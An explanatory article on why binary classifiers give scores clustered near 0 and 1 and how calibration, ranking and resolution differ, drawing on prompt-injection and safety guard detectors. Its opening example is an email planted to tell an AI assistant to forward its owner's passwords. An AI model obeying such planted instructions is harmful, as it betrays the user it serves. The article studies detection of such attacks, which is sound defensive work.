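# Bimodal confidence scores in binary classifiers, and how to recover a usable measure of doubt

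## What a classifier's score tells its user

A binary classifier is a program that sorts inputs into two classes, such as spam and ordinary mail. Most also return a score between 0 and 1 for one of the classes, called the positive class, and people tend to read that score as a degree of certainty. Suppose a detector screens the text that reaches an AI assistant for prompt injection, meaning instructions that an attacker has planted in an email or web page for the assistant to follow. It returns 0.999 for an email that tells the assistant to forward its owner's passwords, which is an attack, and also 0.999 for the harmless notice "Password updated." Someone with time to check only the doubtful answers can't tell from these scores which one to check.

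The error in this example is close to a real one. In *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) ran fifteen prompt-injection detectors on the outputs of tools that AI agents call, such as a calendar or a banking system. One of them, PIGuard, gave that exact password notice a score of 1.00.

A classifier's scores are called bimodal, or polarised, when nearly all of them are close to 0 or close to 1. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector and ran it on 1,472 harmless prompts that resemble attacks, many of them about computer security. It scored 62.8% of the prompts at 0.1 or below and 32.1% at 0.9 or above, leaving about 5% in between.

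### From input to score

A classifier first reduces its input to a single number, the logit z, which can take any value. In a linear model z is a weighted sum of features of the input: in the simplest of Shire and Kim's detectors, words such as "disregard" and "internal" add to it. In a neural network the last layer computes it. The logistic function then squashes z into a score:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

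Inverting the formula gives z = ln(p / (1 − p)), so the logit is the logarithm of the odds. A logit of 0 gives a score of 0.5, and each one-unit increase in the logit multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| Logit z | Score p | Odds for the positive class |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | about 7 to 1 |
| 6 | 0.9975 | about 400 to 1 |
| 12 | 0.999994 | about 163,000 to 1 |

Between the last two rows, the odds grow by a factor of 400 while the score rises by only 0.0025. Software that prints three decimals shows 1.000 for every logit above 7.6, so the user can't tell those inputs apart. This is called saturation, and it matters because ordinary training keeps enlarging the logits even after the classifier's answers are right.

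A threshold turns the score into a decision. The usual threshold is 0.5, a logit of 0, so the classifier flags every input that scores 0.5 or more. A higher threshold produces fewer false alarms and more missed positives. Each threshold gives one pair of error rates, called an operating point. Many systems also set a threshold on confidence, the score of the class the classifier chose. If p is the classifier's score, confidence is max(p, 1 − p), so a score of 0.03 is a "no" with confidence 0.97. In this arrangement, called selective prediction, the systems accept answers above the confidence threshold automatically and send the rest to a person or a stronger model.

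### Calibration, ranking and resolution

Calibration is agreement between scores and frequencies: of the inputs with a score of 0.8, about 80% turn out to be positive. Ranking is how well the scores order the inputs. Good ranking puts positives above negatives and, for selective prediction, gives wrong answers less confidence than right ones. Resolution is the number of distinct, well-spread values that the scores take, and so the number of places where a threshold can go. (In weather forecasting, and in some machine learning papers, "resolution" has an older meaning that is closer to ranking.)

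A classifier can have any one of these without the other two. The table shows three invented detectors on the same eight messages.

| Message | Truth | Calibrated only | Ranks only | Resolves only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | attack | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.91 |
| 2 | attack | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 3 | attack | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.42 |
| 4 | attack | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| 5 | harmless | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.78 |
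| 6 | harmless | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.67 |
| 7 | harmless | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.28 |
| 8 | harmless | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The "calibrated only" detector's scores are correct, since half of the messages are attacks, but they are useless. The "ranks only" detector separates the classes perfectly, but its scores are far off. Every message it scores at 0.30 is an attack, and a threshold of 0.5 misses all four attacks. The "resolves only" detector gives eight different scores, but an attack is as likely to score below a harmless message as above it.

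The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts the answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, with each bin weighted by its size:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) · |acc_m − conf_m|

n_m is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, and acc_m and conf_m are the bin's accuracy and mean confidence. With the 0.5 threshold and two bins, one for confidence below 0.75 and one for confidence above it, the "ranks only" detector has four answers at confidence 0.70, all wrong, and four at 0.90, all right. Its ECE is therefore ½ · 0.70 + ½ · 0.10 = 0.40. The ECE is about 0.25 for the "resolves only" detector and 0 for the "calibrated only" detector.

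A low ECE is therefore weak evidence that scores are useful or safe. *Beyond ECE* (Martin-Maroto, Abderrahaman-Elena and de Polavieja, 2026) points out that ECE treats a gap of 0.05 between confidence and accuracy alike at every confidence level. In 100 answers, a gap of 0.05 from overconfidence means 50 errors instead of the expected 45 at a confidence of 0.55, but 10 instead of 5 at 0.95. The paper proposes a ratio that divides each error by the error rate its confidence implied. Among 100 answers, one wrong answer at 0.999 raises the ECE by at most 0.01 but pushes this ratio to 10 or more, meaning that a calibrated classifier would need at least ten times as many answers to make one such error on average.

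Recall at 1% false positives measures ranking at the strict thresholds a filter needs. The evaluator sets the threshold so that the classifier flags at most 1% of the negatives, then reports the share of positives it still catches. The table has only four harmless messages, too few for a 1% rate, but it allows a similar test with no false alarms. In that test, the "ranks only" detector catches all four attacks, the "resolves only" detector catches one, and the "calibrated only" detector catches none. Evaluators choose such a strict rate because attacks are rare. Shire and Kim calculated that with 999 harmless inputs for every attack, only 7% of their strongest detector's alarms would be genuine. Recall also depends on the test inputs. Liu found that at 1% false positives, PIGuard caught 95.1% of attacks on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code that had supplied part of PIGuard's training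 data, and 2.1% on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated agent tasks.

The risk-coverage curve describes selective prediction. For each confidence threshold, it plots coverage (the share of cases the system answers automatically) against risk (the error rate among those answers). The "ranks only" detector has two points on its curve, with no errors at 50% coverage and a 50% error rate at full coverage. The "calibrated only" detector has a single point. The "resolves only" detector has eight, but its most confident answer is wrong, and after that the error rate stays near 50%.

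Evaluations most often leave out a score's resolution, the number of distinct levels it can take. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026), in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification*, measured the effect of low resolution by asking language models yes/no questions and having them state their confidence. On one task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, GPT-4o-mini ranked the cases very well, with an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.963 out of 1. But it stated only two levels of confidence, so an operator had only two thresholds to choose from. A score that combined ten narrower questions ranked the cases about equally well (0.966) and offered 228 levels. Sun and colleagues observe that an operator who wants to automate the most confident 70% of cases may find no threshold that does so with a coarse score.

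In practice, too, a classifier can be well calibrated but rank cases poorly. *The Manokhin Probability Matrix* (Manokhin, 2026) compared 21 classifiers on 30 yes/no tasks. One returned the overall share of positives for every input, and on every task it came first for calibration and last for ranking. Milder versions of this are easy to miss. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared confidence signals on 842 test questions. The models' stated confidence had an ECE of 0.037, against 0.070 for the agreement among ten repeated answers, but agreement separated the cases twice as well. Stated confidence had a low ECE because it stayed near the base rate of 28%.

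*ShiftGuard* (2026) reports the same split between calibration and ranking for image classification. Adding a third signal to an estimate of the error probability improved the ECE from 0.026 to 0.019, but the area under the curve for ranking errors fell by about 0.042. *ShiftGuard* puts little weight on the small gain in ECE, which rests on few errors, but the loss in ranking was large compared with the sampling noise.

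### Three causes of the same histogram

A histogram of scores with one peak near 0 and another near 1 can come from an easy task, from overconfidence, or from scores that have lost their ranking or become tied, and you cannot tell which from its shape.

On an easy task, extreme scores are right. *Rethinking Early Stopping* (2025) divides a classifier's error into calibration error and refinement error, which is the uncertainty about the true class that remains once the score is known. If the score completely determines the class, refinement error is zero and calibrated scores can only be 0 or 1, so a perfect classifier would produce two peaks. *Uncertainty Quantification for Computer-Use Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern when Google's Gemini model had to locate items on computer screens and rate its own doubt. Of 273 answers, 125 clustered around a doubt score of 0.06, and 95.2% of these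 were correct. The other 148 clustered at 1.00, and 2.0% of these were correct. In case (a), the scores should be left alone, since there is little doubt to recover and adjustment can make them worse. When Manokhin recalibrated CatBoost, a method whose scores were already good, its log-loss (a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities) rose by 2.1% on average.

An overconfident classifier gives scores that are too extreme for its accuracy, but its logits still rank the inputs sensibly. Suppose answers with a logit of 6 are right 88% of the time and answers with a logit of 12 are right 98% of the time. Their scores, 0.9975 and 0.999994, both overstate the accuracy. Dividing the logits by 3 gives 2 and 4, and the new scores, 0.881 and 0.982, match the accuracy. Because the ranking is already informative, the classifier only needs a new scale, fitted on labelled examples. Temperature scaling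 does this by dividing every logit by the same fitted number.

Readers can easily mistake a classifier's overconfidence for well-founded certainty. *DeBERTa-Sentinel* (2026), a paper on detecting AI-written text, presents the clustering of scores near 0 and 1 as a strength, and its detector does rank texts very well. But the best threshold was 0.984, so a text that scores 0.97 is classified as human, which is hard to square with a 97% chance that a machine wrote it. Good ranking combined with such a high threshold suggests that the clustering comes at least partly from overconfidence.

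When scores no longer rank inputs by doubt, doubtful and sure inputs receive similar scores. Sometimes the scores are exactly equal, and the result of an evaluation can then depend on how it treats ties. *Screen Before You Interpret* (2026), which proposes a check on the confidence that language models state, initially split each model's answers at its median confidence. So many answers fell on the median that 31 of 33 models passed when those answers counted as high confidence, while 28 failed when they counted as low. In other cases, the scores differ but put the inputs in the wrong order. Case (c) requires information from outside the score or a newly trained classifier, because no formula applied to the score alone can separate equal scores, and no order-preserving formula can correct a wrong order.

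If scores are rounded, a user who sees "1.000" for several inputs can't tell which one the classifier scored highest, but whoever runs the classifier may still be able to tell from the logits.

One classifier can fall under different cases for different inputs. On ordinary test data, Shire and Kim's detector ranked attacks above harmless prompts almost perfectly, with 98.4% recall at 1% false positives. It was overconfident on this data, and temperature scaling halved its ECE. On harmless prompts that resemble attacks, the same scaling left the false alarm rate unchanged at 38.3%. Many of those prompts scored as high as real attacks, and no threshold on the benchmark cut their false alarm rate to 10% while keeping the detector's overall performance.

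### What a score of 0.5 leaves out

Even when a classifier returns a middling score, the user can't tell the cause from the score alone. Krstajic, Buturovic and colleagues (2017), in *Binary classification models with "Uncertain" predictions*, note that a score of 0.5 can mean that the evidence for the two classes is equally strong, or that the input is so unlike the training data that the model has no basis for choosing either. A person would distinguish the two by saying "fifty-fifty" in the first case and "don't know" in the second.

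The technical names are aleatoric uncertainty, for doubt that lies in the case itself, and epistemic uncertainty, for doubt that comes from lack of knowledge. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates them with heads and tails. Nobody can say how a fair coin will land. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but can look it up in a dictionary. The difference affects what to do with a doubtful case. A second reader may do no better with an ambiguous message, but someone who knows the material can often resolve an unfamiliar one at once.

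The standard way to separate the two compares several models that all fit the training data, using entropy, which measures the uncertainty in a yes/no probability and runs from 0 bits at p = 0 or 1 to 1 bit at 0.5:

entropy of the average score = average entropy of the single scores + disagreement

The first term on the right is the aleatoric uncertainty and the second is the epistemic uncertainty. If two models both return 0.5, the average score is 0.5 and the total uncertainty is 1 bit, all of it aleatoric. If one returns 0.01 and the other 0.99, the average and total are the same, but each model's entropy is only 0.08 bits, so the remaining 0.92 bits are epistemic.

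Krstajic and colleagues found this effect in drug data. One of their models gave the compound memantine a probability of 0.7 and indoramin 0.6, so indoramin looked more doubtful. They retrained the model many times, leaving out one training compound each time. Memantine's score ranged from 0.42 to 0.75, crossing 0.5, while indoramin's stayed between 0.54 and 0.67.

Textbooks often define epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) shows that this definition conflicts with the entropy measure. In his example, all the training data come from one region, where labels are coin flips, but the model must predict a label in a second region, where a hidden fact fixes it. The entropy measure classes the doubt about that label as wholly epistemic, yet a million more examples from the first region would not reduce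 it, while a single example from the second would remove it.

The measure also has practical weaknesses. Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, review benchmarks in which the aleatoric and epistemic estimates rise and fall together so closely that they are almost interchangeable. In their own test, five networks trained on photographs of animals and vehicles did not disagree systematically more about pictures of house numbers than about familiar images. Models that extrapolate in the same direction can all be confident and wrong, in which case they neither disagree nor score near 0.5. Aldomà and colleagues therefore argue for a third category, domain uncertainty, which is doubt about whether the input is of the kind the classifier was trained on. Measuring it requires a model of the inputs themselves, which a classifier's score does not provide.

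## How training pushes scores towards 0 and 1

Most classifiers, from logistic regression to large neural networks, learn by lowering a penalty called the cross-entropy loss on labelled examples. A positive example with score p adds −ln p to the loss, and a negative one adds −ln(1 − p). So a positive example adds 0.105 at a score of 0.9, 0.010 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. The loss never reaches zero, so training can always lower it further by moving correct scores closer to 0 or 1.

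### A loss without a minimum

A minimal training set has one positive example at x = 1 and one negative example at x = −1. The classifier has a single weight w, which starts at 0, and its logit is z = wx. Both examples have the same loss, ln(1 + e^(−w)), which keeps falling however large w becomes.

Training usually works by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. If the steps are infinitely small, a simplification called gradient flow, the weight grows at the rate

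dw/dt = 1 / (1 + e^w)

Multiplying both sides by (1 + e^w) and integrating from w = 0 at t = 0 gives

w + e^w = t + 1

For large t, the term e^w dominates, so the weight w grows like ln t. Each tenfold increase in training time adds about 2.3 to the weight.

| Training time t | Weight w | Score at x = 1 | Score at x = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 0.898 | 0.748 |
| 100 | 4.57 | 0.990 | 0.908 |
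| 1,000 | 6.90 | 0.999 | 0.969 |
| 10,000 | 9.21 | 0.9999 | 0.990 |
| 1,000,000 | 13.82 | 0.999999 | 0.999 |

The classifier gets both training examples right as soon as w exceeds 0, and further training changes only how extreme the scores are. An input at x = 0.5 lies halfway between the positive example and the decision boundary. The training set has no examples there, and so no evidence of how often such inputs are positive, yet the classifier gives this input a score of 0.97 at t = 1,000. An input at x = 3, far beyond the training data, gets a score even closer to 1.

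Contradictory labels would stop w from growing. If the training set had many examples at each of the two points, and 1% of the labels at each point were flipped, the loss would be lowest at w = ln 99, or about 4.6. The score at x = 1 would then be 0.99, which matches the fraction of positive labels there.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved the general result for linear classifiers with any number of features. It applies whenever the training data are linearly separable, meaning that some choice of weights classifies every training example correctly. The weights then follow

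w(t) = ŵ ln t + ρ(t)

Here ŵ is the shortest weight vector that gives every training example a logit of at least 1 on the correct side. It points in the max-margin direction, which places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples. The remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets. In the one-feature case ŵ is 1, which matches the growth of w as ln t.

The direction of the weight vector decides which answers the classifier gives. After t training steps, its distance from its limit has shrunk only as 1/ln t. The length of the vector sets how extreme the scores are, and it grows without bound. A test input on the wrong side of the final boundary therefore gets an increasingly confident wrong score. Soudry and colleagues show that a single such input in the validation data (labelled examples kept out of training) makes the validation loss grow like ln t.

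Soudry and colleagues saw the same pattern in a neural network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Between epoch 50 and epoch 4,000 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), the validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9%, while the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 and the norm, or length, of the weights doubled. They conclude that the rising loss does not mean the model is getting worse, and they advise developers to watch the error rate when deciding when to stop training. That is sound advice for someone who needs only the decisions, but it is a problem for anyone who relies on the scores, because the model assigns more extreme scores to its remaining wrong answers.

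The gain in accuracy is not guaranteed either. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) studies data whose labels are partly random, so the true probabilities lie well inside the range from 0 to 1. With more features than examples, the training data are still separable, which means a linear classifier can fit every label, including the random ones. If gradient descent runs to convergence, the loss on new inputs grows without limit and the calibration error stays above a fixed positive amount. If it stops at the right moment, the scores approach the true probabilities as the number of examples grows. For a broad class of these problems, a classifier that fits every training label also needs exponentially many examples to come close to the best possible error rate, while one stopped early needs only polynomially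 many. The stopping time in the proof depends on the true weights, which are unknown in practice, so the theorem shows that a good stopping point exists but not how to find it.

Part of this theory carries over to neural networks. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) reviews results for networks in which multiplying all the weights by one factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Once the training loss of such a network is small enough, gradient flow drives it to zero, which requires the logits to grow without bound. These theorems don't cover networks with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. Most current image and language models have skip connections, so the evidence on those models comes from experiments.

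### Training after accuracy has levelled off

*On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) compared a small network of an older design with a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in a hundred classes. The small network's average confidence matched its accuracy, while the deep network was more accurate but far too confident. In another 110-layer network, the test loss began to climb after the training step size was cut at epoch 250. The test error kept falling, from 29% to 27%, so the network was overfitting in its probabilities but not in its decisions.

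*Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) found that, in a 50-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the rise in test loss came entirely from misclassified images, while the loss on correctly classified images kept falling. Guo and colleagues also found that strengthening weight decay, a penalty on large weights, kept improving calibration well past the strength that gave the best accuracy. A penalty has a similar effect in the one-feature example, where adding 0.005w² to the loss stops the weight at about 3.4 and the score at x = 1 at 0.97.

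Studies from 2025 and 2026 give a more mixed picture of current models. Xie, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Train Away Uncertainty*, followed three models through training, among them the language model Llama3-8B. In all three, the expected calibration error reached its lowest point early and then rose, while accuracy improved only slightly. The fully trained Llama3-8B was too confident on three sets of multiple-choice science questions:

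| Question set | Accuracy | ECE | Average confidence, if the whole gap is overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 81.3% | 17.2% | 98.5% |
| ARC-Easy | 92.8% | 6.5% | 99.3% |
| SciQ | 93.4% | 6.4% | 99.8% |

The last column, the sum of the first two numbers, hardly changes with question difficulty. A user who saw only the confidence could not tell that the model's error rate was about three times as high on the first set as on the third.

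Xie and colleagues also sorted CIFAR-10 pictures into "certain" and "uncertain" groups by the network's confidence at epoch 60, early in training. With further training, the uncertain group's average confidence rose until it nearly matched the certain group's. They interpret this as the network losing its awareness of uncertainty. However, average confidence cannot show whether the network has also stopped ranking uncertain pictures below certain ones, because the logits may still separate groups whose scores look alike.

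*Rethinking Early Stopping* suggests that the ranking of examples often stays informative as scores move towards 0 and 1. It measured calibration error and refinement error (the uncertainty that remains once the score is known) separately during training, and found that they were lowest at different epochs. In its CIFAR-10 example, refinement error was still falling after the total loss had begun to rise. The later network therefore gave worse probabilities, but its scores held more information about the classes, which rescaling could recover.

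The same paper explains the mismatch with a simplified model in which each class forms a bell-shaped cloud of points. The length of a linear classifier's weight vector sets its "confidence level", and the direction sets its "expertise level", which measures how well the classifier separates the clouds. The classifier is calibrated when the two levels are equal. Training does not force them to be equal, so the length can keep growing after the expertise has levelled off.

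The number of passes through the data also affects calibration. *Rethinking Early Stopping* notes that large models that see a huge dataset only once are often well calibrated, because they have little chance to overfit any single example. Fine-tuning, which adapts such a model to a specific task using a smaller labelled set, usually repeats the same examples over several epochs and can undo that calibration. Developers often build detectors of prompt injection or AI-written text this way, so a well-calibrated base model does not guarantee a well-calibrated detector. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) describes a similar decline in language models that answer in words. Their next-word probabilities are generally well calibrated after the first stage of training but less so after the later stages, which teach them to follow instructions and please human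 raters. Writing out reasoning before the verdict can make the final probability even more extreme.

Some recent image models are underconfident instead. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports this for ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in a thousand classes. ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time with an ECE of 0.094, against 81.8% and 0.038 for an older vision transformer. The newer models differ from the older ones in design, pretraining and safeguards against overfitting, so the comparison does not show which change mattered. The results also did not hold on four sets of medical images, where convolutional networks (an older family of designs that includes ConvNeXt) were the best calibrated regardless of generation. Medical datasets are smaller and some have only two classes, so they are probably a better guide to a typical detector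 than ImageNet is.

### Labels that hide disagreement

Suppose ten annotators read a message and seven call it harmful. The makers of a dataset usually record only the majority label, 1, so the classifier trains as if all ten had agreed. With a target of 1, the loss for a score p is −ln p, which is lowest at p = 1. With a target of 0.7, the loss is −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7.

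Binary labels can push scores towards 0 and 1 when each label is a majority vote among several annotators. If 70% of people would call each of a thousand similar messages harmful, one annotator per message produces about 700 labels of 1 and 300 of 0, and a classifier that cannot memorise individual messages learns a score near 0.7. With ten annotators voting on each message and ties broken at random, about 90% of the labels are 1, and the classifier learns a score near 0.9. With a hundred annotators, nearly every label is 1. The score of 0.9 is an accurate probability that a ten-person vote will label a message harmful, but it overstates the share of people who would call it harmful. A calibration test that also uses majority labels cannot detect this overstatement.

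Cheng, Asi and Duchi (2022), in *How many labelers do you have?*, calculated the size of this effect for logistic regression. In their model, m annotators label each example independently according to the same true weights. Training on all the individual labels recovers those weights. Training on majority votes recovers the right direction but multiplies the weights, and so the logits, by a factor that grows roughly as √m. Going from 3 annotators to 12 would thus about double the logits, so labels checked by more people produce more extreme scores. The proof assumes normally distributed features, but majority labels also led to uncalibrated classifiers in experiments on real data. When annotators do not behave as the model assumes, however, majority votes are the more robust choice for finding the right direction.

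Disagreement is common in safety data. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) had several language models label BeaverTails, a dataset of safety judgements, and each pair of models gave conflicting labels on 10–20% of the samples. People disagreed more often in HateXplain, a set of about 20,000 social media posts in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) found disagreement on 48.7% of HateXplain's training posts. They then trained the same language model in three ways and tested each version on 405 posts where the annotators were split between "hate speech" and "offensive".

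| Training labels | Accuracy on disputed posts | Mean confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 59.5% | 0.710 |
| Share of votes for each label | 60.5% | 0.648 |
| Separate output for each annotator, then averaged | 55.3% | 0.495 |

Training on majority labels made the model more confident in its wrong answers, as the theory predicts, but 0.71 is far from a polarised score on a three-class scale that runs from 0.33 to 1. After three epochs of fine-tuning, label aggregation alone had not pushed the scores to the extremes. Training on the share of votes, one of several changes to training that can soften scores, brought only a modest improvement here. Each post has only three labels, so a two-to-one split may reflect a misreading as well as a real difference of opinion. None of the alternatives raised accuracy much, and Muhumuza and colleagues argue that the remedy has to come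 earlier, in how annotators label the data.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Some classifiers return extreme scores even without long training because they treat overlapping evidence as independent. The standard example is naive Bayes, an old and simple method for filtering spam. For each feature, such as a word, it estimates how many times more often the feature appears in spam than in ordinary mail. It then multiplies these likelihood ratios for all the features in a message, which is correct only if the features occur independently within each class.

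Suppose that half of all mail is spam and that the word "wire" is nine times as common in spam as in other mail. A message that contains "wire" has odds of 9 to 1 of being spam, which is a score of 0.9. If "wire" and "transfer" always appear together, "transfer" has the same ratio and adds no information. Naive Bayes still multiplies 9 by 9, gets odds of 81 to 1 and returns 0.988. Ten words that always occur together, each with a ratio of 2, produce odds of 1,024 to 1 and a score of 0.999, although the correct score is 0.67.

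On the logit scale, each extra copy of a clue adds the same amount again, so two copies double the logit. If every message contained the same number of copies, dividing all the logits by that number would correct the scores. In real messages the number varies, which also distorts the ranking. Naive Bayes correctly gives a score of 0.952 to a message with a single independent clue of ratio 20. It gives the "wire transfer" message 0.988 instead of 0.9 and so ranks it higher, an error that no order-preserving rescaling can correct.

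Logistic regression avoids this error because it fits all the weights together. If two features are identical, their weights only have to add up to ln 9. The error returns when a developer adds the logits of two detectors that rely on the same cues.

Boosted decision trees, which combine many small trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones, can instead pull scores away from 0 and 1. Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana reported this effect in 2005, and found that naive Bayes pushed scores outwards. If a score is the weighted share of trees that vote for a class, it can reach 1 only when every tree agrees. A few trees voting the other way are enough to keep the score of a clear case well below 1, which makes the case look more doubtful than it is.

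### Model size is not the whole cause

A common explanation for overconfidence is that modern networks are too large. The survey *Calibration in Deep Learning* (2023) names their high capacity as the underlying cause. Guo and colleagues found that calibration error rose as they made their networks deeper or wider, although they said they could not claim causality. The theory of separable data offers a mechanism, since a larger model can fit more of its training labels exactly, and training can then enlarge its logits.

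Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) proved in *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* that logistic regression can be overconfident even when the model has no excess capacity. They assumed that the data follow a logistic model with d features and that the number of examples n is much larger than d. Under these assumptions, logistic regression without a penalty on the weights is overconfident at every confidence level between 0.5 and 1, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n.

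The reason lies in the errors of the fitted weights, which never match the true ones exactly. Bai and colleagues assume independent, normally distributed features. In that case, the true share of positives among inputs that score p is the average, over a standard normal variable Z, of

σ( (‖w*‖ / ‖ŵ‖) · cos θ · z_p + sin θ · ‖w*‖ · Z )

Here σ is the logistic function, z_p is the logit of the score p, w* and ŵ are the true and fitted weights, ‖·‖ is a vector's length, and θ is the angle between w* and ŵ. If ŵ is too long, the first factor is below 1 and shrinks the logit. If ŵ points in a slightly wrong direction, cos θ shrinks the logit further, because part of the logit reflects chance patterns in the training data. The term with Z represents evidence the fitted weights miss, and averaging over it pulls the true share a little closer to 0.5.

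Suppose the true weights have length 1, the fitted weights have length 1.2, and the cosine of the angle between them is 0.9. Inputs with a score of 0.9 have a fitted logit of 2.20, but their true logits average 1.65. Averaging over the variation in the true logits gives a true share of positives of about 0.83.

In simulations with 100 features and between 400 and 10,000 examples, logistic regression was overconfident at every sample size, and more so with fewer examples. It was also overconfident on real photographs from five CIFAR-10 classes, with 25,000 images and 3,072 features each. The ratio of features to examples, d/n, can easily be high in practice. For example, a developer who uses a language model to turn each prompt into 1,000 numbers, then fits a linear detector on 4,000 labelled prompts, has a d/n of 0.25.

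With 100 features and 10,000 examples the gap is small, so this effect alone does not turn moderate scores into polarised ones. A penalty on the weights usually reduces it. Overconfidence is also not inevitable, since Bai and colleagues constructed a replacement for the logistic function that makes the classifier slightly underconfident for scores between 0.50 and 0.51. Still, the proof shows that a classifier can be overconfident without excess capacity. The underconfident image models that Hekler and colleagues tested suggest that excess capacity is not enough to cause overconfidence either. Xie and colleagues' models went from well calibrated to overconfident during training while their size stayed the same, which suggests that the length of training and the repetition of examples also contribute.

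### When extreme scores are right

Very large weights bring a linear classifier close to a step function, with almost every score near 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues call such a classifier overconfident unless the input almost completely determines the label. When the input does determine the label, as on the easy tasks already described, further training brings the scores closer to the correct values. Suppose that in the one-feature example inputs occur only at x = 1, where the label is always positive, and at x = −1, where it is always negative. At t = 10 the classifier gives inputs at x = 1 a score of 0.898 when the correct score is 1, so it is underconfident, and it remains slightly underconfident at every finite t.

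Some real tasks come close to this, such as telling Japanese text from English. A test set can show that scores near 0 and 1 are justified there, but only up to a limit that depends on its size. If a classifier makes no errors on 1,000 test inputs, its true error rate could be as high as about 0.3% (at the 95% confidence level), which supports a confidence of 0.997. A logit of 12 implies one error in about 163,000 answers, and confirming that would take nearly half a million test inputs with no errors.

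## Language models as yes/no classifiers

The classifiers described so far end in a layer that computes a logit for the task. A large language model has no such layer, so a developer writes a prompt such as "Is this message safe or unsafe?" and the model answers in words. Developers use language models this way to grade other models' answers, to check claims against a source, and to screen an AI system's inputs or outputs for attacks and harmful content. Models used for this screening are called guard models. Developers still need a numerical score to set a threshold, and there are three common ways to get one.

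### Where the number comes from

A language model generates text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A developer who can read these probabilities can compare those of the two verdict words:

p = P("unsafe") / (P("unsafe") + P("safe"))

This score is called the token probability. If a and b are the model's raw outputs for the two words, the formula reduces to p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b))), so a − b is a logit. The score can take any value between 0 and 1, but if a − b is far from 0 on nearly every input, nearly all scores will be close to 0 or 1.

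The prompt can also ask the model to write a confidence figure next to its verdict. This verbalised confidence refers to the answer the model chose, so the developer has to convert it into a score for the positive class. If "unsafe" is the positive class, "unsafe, 95%" becomes 0.95 and "safe, 95%" becomes 0.05. Sun and colleagues note that evaluations often skip this conversion, which makes language models look less reliable as classifiers than they are. Verbalised confidence is also coarse, because models keep writing the same few round numbers.

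A developer can estimate confidence by asking the model the same question several times, with some randomness in how it picks its words, and counting the answers. Four yes/no answers can split 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2, which gives three levels of confidence, and ten answers give six. If the model always repeats its answer to a given question, every input gets a confidence of 1.

### Reasoning before the verdict

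Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers of guard models have adopted the practice to try to get better verdicts. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) measured how this reasoning affects token probabilities in two tasks. In safety classification, the model judged whether a user's message or an AI system's reply was safe. In hallucination detection, it judged whether a given source text supported an answer.

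They ran eleven models in two modes. Five of the models were general-purpose, three were built for reasoning, and three had been fine-tuned for one of the tasks. In the reasoning mode, the model wrote its reasoning before its verdict. In the direct mode, it gave only the verdict, and the researchers inserted an empty reasoning section for models that reason by default. In both modes, they appended the opening of the verdict line and read the probabilities of the two possible labels. The table shows the results for a version of Llama-3-8B fine-tuned for safety classification, averaged over nine test sets.

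| Measure | With reasoning | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 | 80.6% | 76.9% |
| Recall at 5% false positives | 46.0% | 62.6% |
| Recall at 3% false positives | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| Recall at 1% false positives | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| Recall at 0.1% false positives | 3.7% | 19.8% |

Reasoning made the classifier more accurate at the usual threshold but much worse at strict ones. At 0.5, the reasoning mode flagged 15.3% of the safe inputs, so an operator who can tolerate only 1% has to raise the threshold substantially. This is difficult because most scores in the reasoning mode fell below 0.1 or above 0.9, including many of the wrong ones. In the direct mode, many scores lay between 0.3 and 0.7, and wrong answers tended to have lower confidence.

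To see where the extreme scores came from, Chegini and colleagues cut the reasoning off after each token and measured the verdict probability at that point. For one harmless message from ToxicChat, a set of real messages to a chatbot, the probability of being unsafe rose from 9% to 99% during the reasoning. The average score across all the false positives also rose steadily. Some rise was bound to appear because the average includes only inputs that ended above 0.5. The final scores are stronger evidence, because they were close to 1 when anything above 0.5 would have counted as a false positive.

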